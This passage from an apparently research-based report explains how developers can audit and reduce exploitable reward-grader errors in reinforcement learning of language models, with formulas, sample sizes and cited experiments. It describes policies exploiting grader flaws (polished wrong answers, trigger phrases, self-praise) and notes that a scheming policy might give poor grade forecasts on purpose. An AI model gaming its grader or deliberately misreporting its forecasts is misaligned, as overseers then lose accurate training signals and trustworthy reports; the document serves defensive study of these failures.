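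Regrading reveals more when developers also have *trusted labels*, which are verdicts from a source they consider reliable, such as an expert panel or a much larger set of unit tests. Let $e_j$ be the chance that the grader misjudges answer $j$ on one reading. If the readings are independent, the share of answers that it misjudges twice is

$$\mathbb{E}[e_j^2] = \bar e^{\,2} + \text{Var}(e_j)$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error rate. Random errors are equally likely on all right answers, so the variance among right answers is zero, and the same holds among wrong answers. With an average error rate of 10%, the grader should therefore misjudge about 1% of right answers twice. If it misjudges 10% of them twice, all of its errors are reproducible.

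This test doesn't require developers to guess which feature matters, but a rare pattern barely changes the result. If the error rate is 60% on 2% of right answers and 9% on the rest, double errors rise only to about 1.5%, from about 1.0% if the same errors were spread evenly.

The errors that regrading exposes also depend on who does it. In an example from Chew and colleagues, a rater twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false, but judges a claim about Venus correctly once and wrongly once. Asking the same rater again exposes only the Venus mistake, because only those two grades differ. A second rater might expose the vitamin D mistake, but if every rater misreads a claim in the same way, only a trusted label will reveal the error.

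An error can be reproducible without being predictable to a policy. In an experiment, Cai and colleagues used a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random, to choose which rewards to flip. Regrading the same answer would have reproduced the flip every time, but a policy could realistically have learned only how often flips occurred for each answer format.

### Compare error rates across features

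Trusted labels also let developers check whether errors are more common on a certain topic or in longer answers. They have to do this separately for right and wrong answers, because random errors can have different rates in the two groups. To distinguish error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

trusted labels. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists.

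| Error rates | Labels per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 60% | About 15 |
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 9% and 10% | About 13,500 |

(The first figure comes from an exact test, because the formula is unreliable for such small groups.) Once developers know where to look, they can therefore easily confirm errors that are frequent enough to make wrong answers worthwhile for a policy.

Finding enough examples of a rare feature is harder. If 2% of episodes have the feature, developers need about 21,500 random draws to collect 430 examples of it. The comparison group is then much larger than necessary, so about 14,300 draws give the same power if the higher error rate is in the rare group. If developers can select episodes by the feature, they need only 860 labels in total. But if the policy gets 90% of tasks right and developers are looking for false positives, only the tenth of random draws where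 it fails are useful, so they need 215,000 draws instead of 21,500.

Testing many features produces false alarms. With 100 features and random errors, about five will appear significant at the 5% level. A standard correction divides the significance level by 100, which raises the required sample size from 430 to about 1,030 labels per group.

These figures assume that the trusted labels are right. Zhu and Kang checked 20 answers that an earlier dataset listed as wrong and found that eight were correct. They then built a stricter filter using language models and manual checks, and it removed 16.4% of the dataset. Their last manual check found no errors in 100 examples, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

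On questions of taste, experts can be a poor standard too. In the model of Liu and colleagues, suppose that careful raters and experts each favour the same answer 70% of the time. A rater who is always careful agrees with the expert on 58% of items, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 56.4%. With $\delta = 0.1$, these raters would agree with themselves on 95% and 86% of items, a much easier difference to detect. For three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check at least 100 to 500 labels per rater. They point out that a company with the budget for this could have the experts do the rating instead.

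Developers can get trusted labels with little effort when they can construct answers whose correct verdict they already know, as Xin did for mathematics. But even a precise average can hide a pattern. Xin estimated that one checker accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 18.1%), but it accepted none of them when the correct value was below 10,000 and all of them otherwise.

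### Train a model to predict the errors

Developers can't list in advance every feature that might predict reward errors, but they can train a model to find them. The model should estimate the chance of an error from everything the policy can observe, including the full task, the policy's reasoning, and any clock or tool output. It should receive nothing else, because a model given the rater's identity, for example, might find a pattern that the policy couldn't use.

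AUC is a better measure of success here than accuracy, because a model that never predicts an error is 90% accurate if the grader errs 10% of the time. AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk of error to a right answer the grader misjudged than to one it judged correctly. If the errors are random, the AUC on new episodes should be close to 0.5. Developers can then repeat the calculation for wrong answers.

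When training reuses tasks, developers need to evaluate the model in two ways. Testing it on new tasks shows whether it has learned a general pattern, while testing it on new attempts at old tasks shows whether errors such as wrong answer keys recur. A model could score 0.5 on the new tasks and nearly 1 on the old ones.

A successful model also reduces the labeling needed for further audits, because developers can label the episodes it ranks as riskiest instead of sampling at random. If the error rate is high in this fresh sample too, the pattern wasn't just an accident of searching through many features.

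If the model fails to predict the errors, they may still be predictable. The auditors might have only a few thousand trusted labels, whereas each policy in the main experiments of Egashira and colleagues received 128,000 grades. The result also depends on the training method. In the pseudorandom-number experiments described earlier, networks learned the larger generators only after starting on smaller ones, so an auditor who skipped that step would have concluded that the numbers were unpredictable.

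### Ask the policy to predict its grade

The most important test is whether the policy itself can predict the grader's errors. After each answer and before grading, developers can have the policy estimate the chance that the grader will accept it. A policy that can tell right answers from wrong ones can forecast most of a good grader's verdicts without predicting any errors, so developers need to check the forecasts separately for right and wrong answers. If errors are random, the forecasts should be uninformative within each group. If the grader accepts right answers more often when the policy gave them a higher chance of acceptance, the policy can predict some of the errors.

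Poor forecasts don't prove that the policy lacks this ability. It might have learned to produce answers that the grader overrates without being able to describe what it learned, and a scheming policy might give poor forecasts on purpose.

Developers can partly address the first problem by training a copy of the policy to forecast grades. If $q$ is the forecast and $\tilde r$ the grade, a suitable penalty is $(q - \tilde r)^2$, which is smallest on average when $q$ equals the true chance of acceptance. Training a copy avoids giving the policy itself practice at modelling the grader.

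### Repeat the tests late in training

All of these tests examine answers that the policy already gives, so they can't detect behaviour that hasn't appeared yet. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, an audit at update 60 would have been too early to catch any of the six planted biases that models later exploited, and an audit at update 400 would still have missed both cases of self-praise.

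A judging model's errors can also become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

As a basic check, developers can compare the false-positive rate at the start and end of training. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 wrong answers from each stage, and wrong answers become scarce as the policy improves. The rate can also rise without exploitation, because the policy's remaining errors tend to be on hard tasks, where the grader may be less reliable. Comparing answers to the same tasks at both stages reduces this problem.

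Developers can search for flaws themselves before the policy finds them. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker looked for wrong software patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It succeeded on 18.4% of sampled problems with one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts, so stopping after one attempt would have missed flaws in about a tenth of the problems.

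### Which errors can developers make random?

Some errors are predictable only because the grading procedure links them to something the policy can observe. Developers can break several of these links.

| Source of the pattern | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Some graders are more lenient | Assign graders secretly and at random | Their average leniency |
| Graders get tired | Shuffle the grading order and hide the time | Errors tied to the answer, such as skimming long ones |
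| The same mistaken grade recurs | Grade afresh each time, or use each task once | Mistakes that the grader repeats |
| One grader has unusual preferences | Use several graders per answer | Preferences that most graders share |

The earlier example of polished answers shows how much secret assignment can help. In long episodes, honest work earned 0.525. Suppose half the graders accept 60% of polished wrong answers in those episodes and the other half accept only 10%. A policy that knows it has a lenient grader can earn 0.67 by polishing. If it doesn't know, the average acceptance rate is 35%, so polishing earns only 0.47 and honest work earns more. But if four out of five graders are lenient, polishing earns 0.59, which is more than honest work, even when the policy doesn't know which kind of grader it has.

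If developers secretly assign each answer to a random grader, the answer's expected reward is its average score across all the graders. The policy can't exploit differences between graders, but it can still exploit any error in the average, such as a mistake that all the graders make.

Random assignment isn't always possible, for example when only two raters read the language of the task. Fresh grading doesn't help when a program has a wrong answer key, because the program will repeat its mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking the keys was the only remedy that worked.

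Majority voting among several graders reduces errors when the errors are independent. If three graders each err 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But voting amplifies a mistake that most graders tend to make. If each grader has a 60% chance of accepting a polished wrong answer, the majority accepts it 65% of the time with three graders and 73% with nine. When all the graders are lenient, a vote of three increases the advantage of polishing over honest work from 0.145 to about 0.21.

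As described earlier, voting helps less when judges are correlated, and more sophisticated ways of combining their verdicts have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi describe one method that beat majority voting on most benchmarks, and a study in which combining verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to voting by independent judges. Neither study tested its methods in reinforcement learning.

Adding random flips to the rewards doesn't remove a shared error either. The flips reduce the advantage of exploiting the error and the advantage of right answers over wrong ones by the same proportion.

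### Alternating with a trusted grader

Developers who can't remove a shared error can use a trusted grader for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues tested this by switching between their flawed arithmetic graders and a perfect one. When the flaw had caused a plateau, using the perfect grader for one update in ten was enough to turn most of the damage into a delay. When the flaw had caused a collapse, the same schedule slowed it only slightly, and they had to use the perfect grader for every second update to prevent it.

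In a run of 500 updates with 256 answers each, these schedules require 12,800 and 64,000 trusted verdicts. Producing that many verdicts takes little compute for arithmetic, but it would be expensive if the trusted grader were a human expert.

The method protected the models' accuracy, but they usually kept the trigger that the flawed grader had rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed grader then accepted every answer, so its updates taught them nothing, and they learned to solve the problems only from the perfect grader's updates.

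Repairing the grader can also leave flaws behind. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers retrained a judging model to reject trick phrases they had found. Average false positives over ten training runs fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. But a new search still found phrases that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

### Correcting for known error rates

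Developers can also adjust the training updates without changing the grader. Besides the reward rescaling described earlier, Cai and colleagues propose a *forward correction* that needs only the false-negative rate $\rho_1$. It multiplies an answer's contribution to the update by $\rho_1$ if the grader accepts the answer and by $\rho_1 - 1$ if the grader rejects it.

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, accepted answers get a weight of 0.2 and rejected answers get −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.70, or −J, for a wrong one. The updates therefore make wrong answers less likely on average, and the lost probability goes to right answers.

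To estimate the false-negative rate, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a small judging model. Suppose the grader accepts 700 answers and rejects 300, and the judge overturns 6 of 30 sampled rejections. That implies about 60 false negatives among 760 right answers, or 8%, if the judge is correct and the grader accepted no wrong answers. With real graders, this approach raised average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone.

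Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Cai and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption, in which the false-positive rate was 20% and the false-negative rate was 5% or 45%, depending on the format. The average score was 20.3 before training, 17.6 after uncorrected training and 31.9 after training with the forward correction. Right answers still earned more on average than wrong ones in every format, since J was at least 0.35.

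Wrong answer keys violate the assumption more severely. The forward correction failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments, described earlier, even though they gave it the true noise rates. It also failed on database queries with real human errors, where models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on repaired data. The correction made results worse for one model with 120 billion parameters.

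### What developers should report

Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol in October 2026, after finding that studies rarely describe their graders in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors.

| Area | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Its identity, version and settings, and separately the grader used for the final evaluation |
| Errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with a confidence interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training; the structure of the errors; the results of deliberate attacks; the rate of invalid responses |
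| Training | A trusted reward alongside the training reward; the best and final versions of the model; results with one attempt and with several; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random rewards and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without answer keys | How often the rewards themselves are correct |
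| Data | Checks of the answer keys; filtering of example solutions by true reward; the verdicts and code |

Xin's results give a good reason to record invalid responses separately. One checker gave no verdict on 12.7% of the harmless rewrites but judged all the others correctly. If developers counted its crashes as rejections, they would mistake a software fault for poor judgement, and would also credit the checker with rejecting wrong answers it had never assessed.

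The protocol sets no sample sizes, and it doesn't include training a model to predict errors or asking the policy to forecast its grades. Developers could therefore follow it completely without testing whether their policy can predict the grader's mistakes. But if they release their verdicts, other researchers can check them against trusted labels and try their own predictors.
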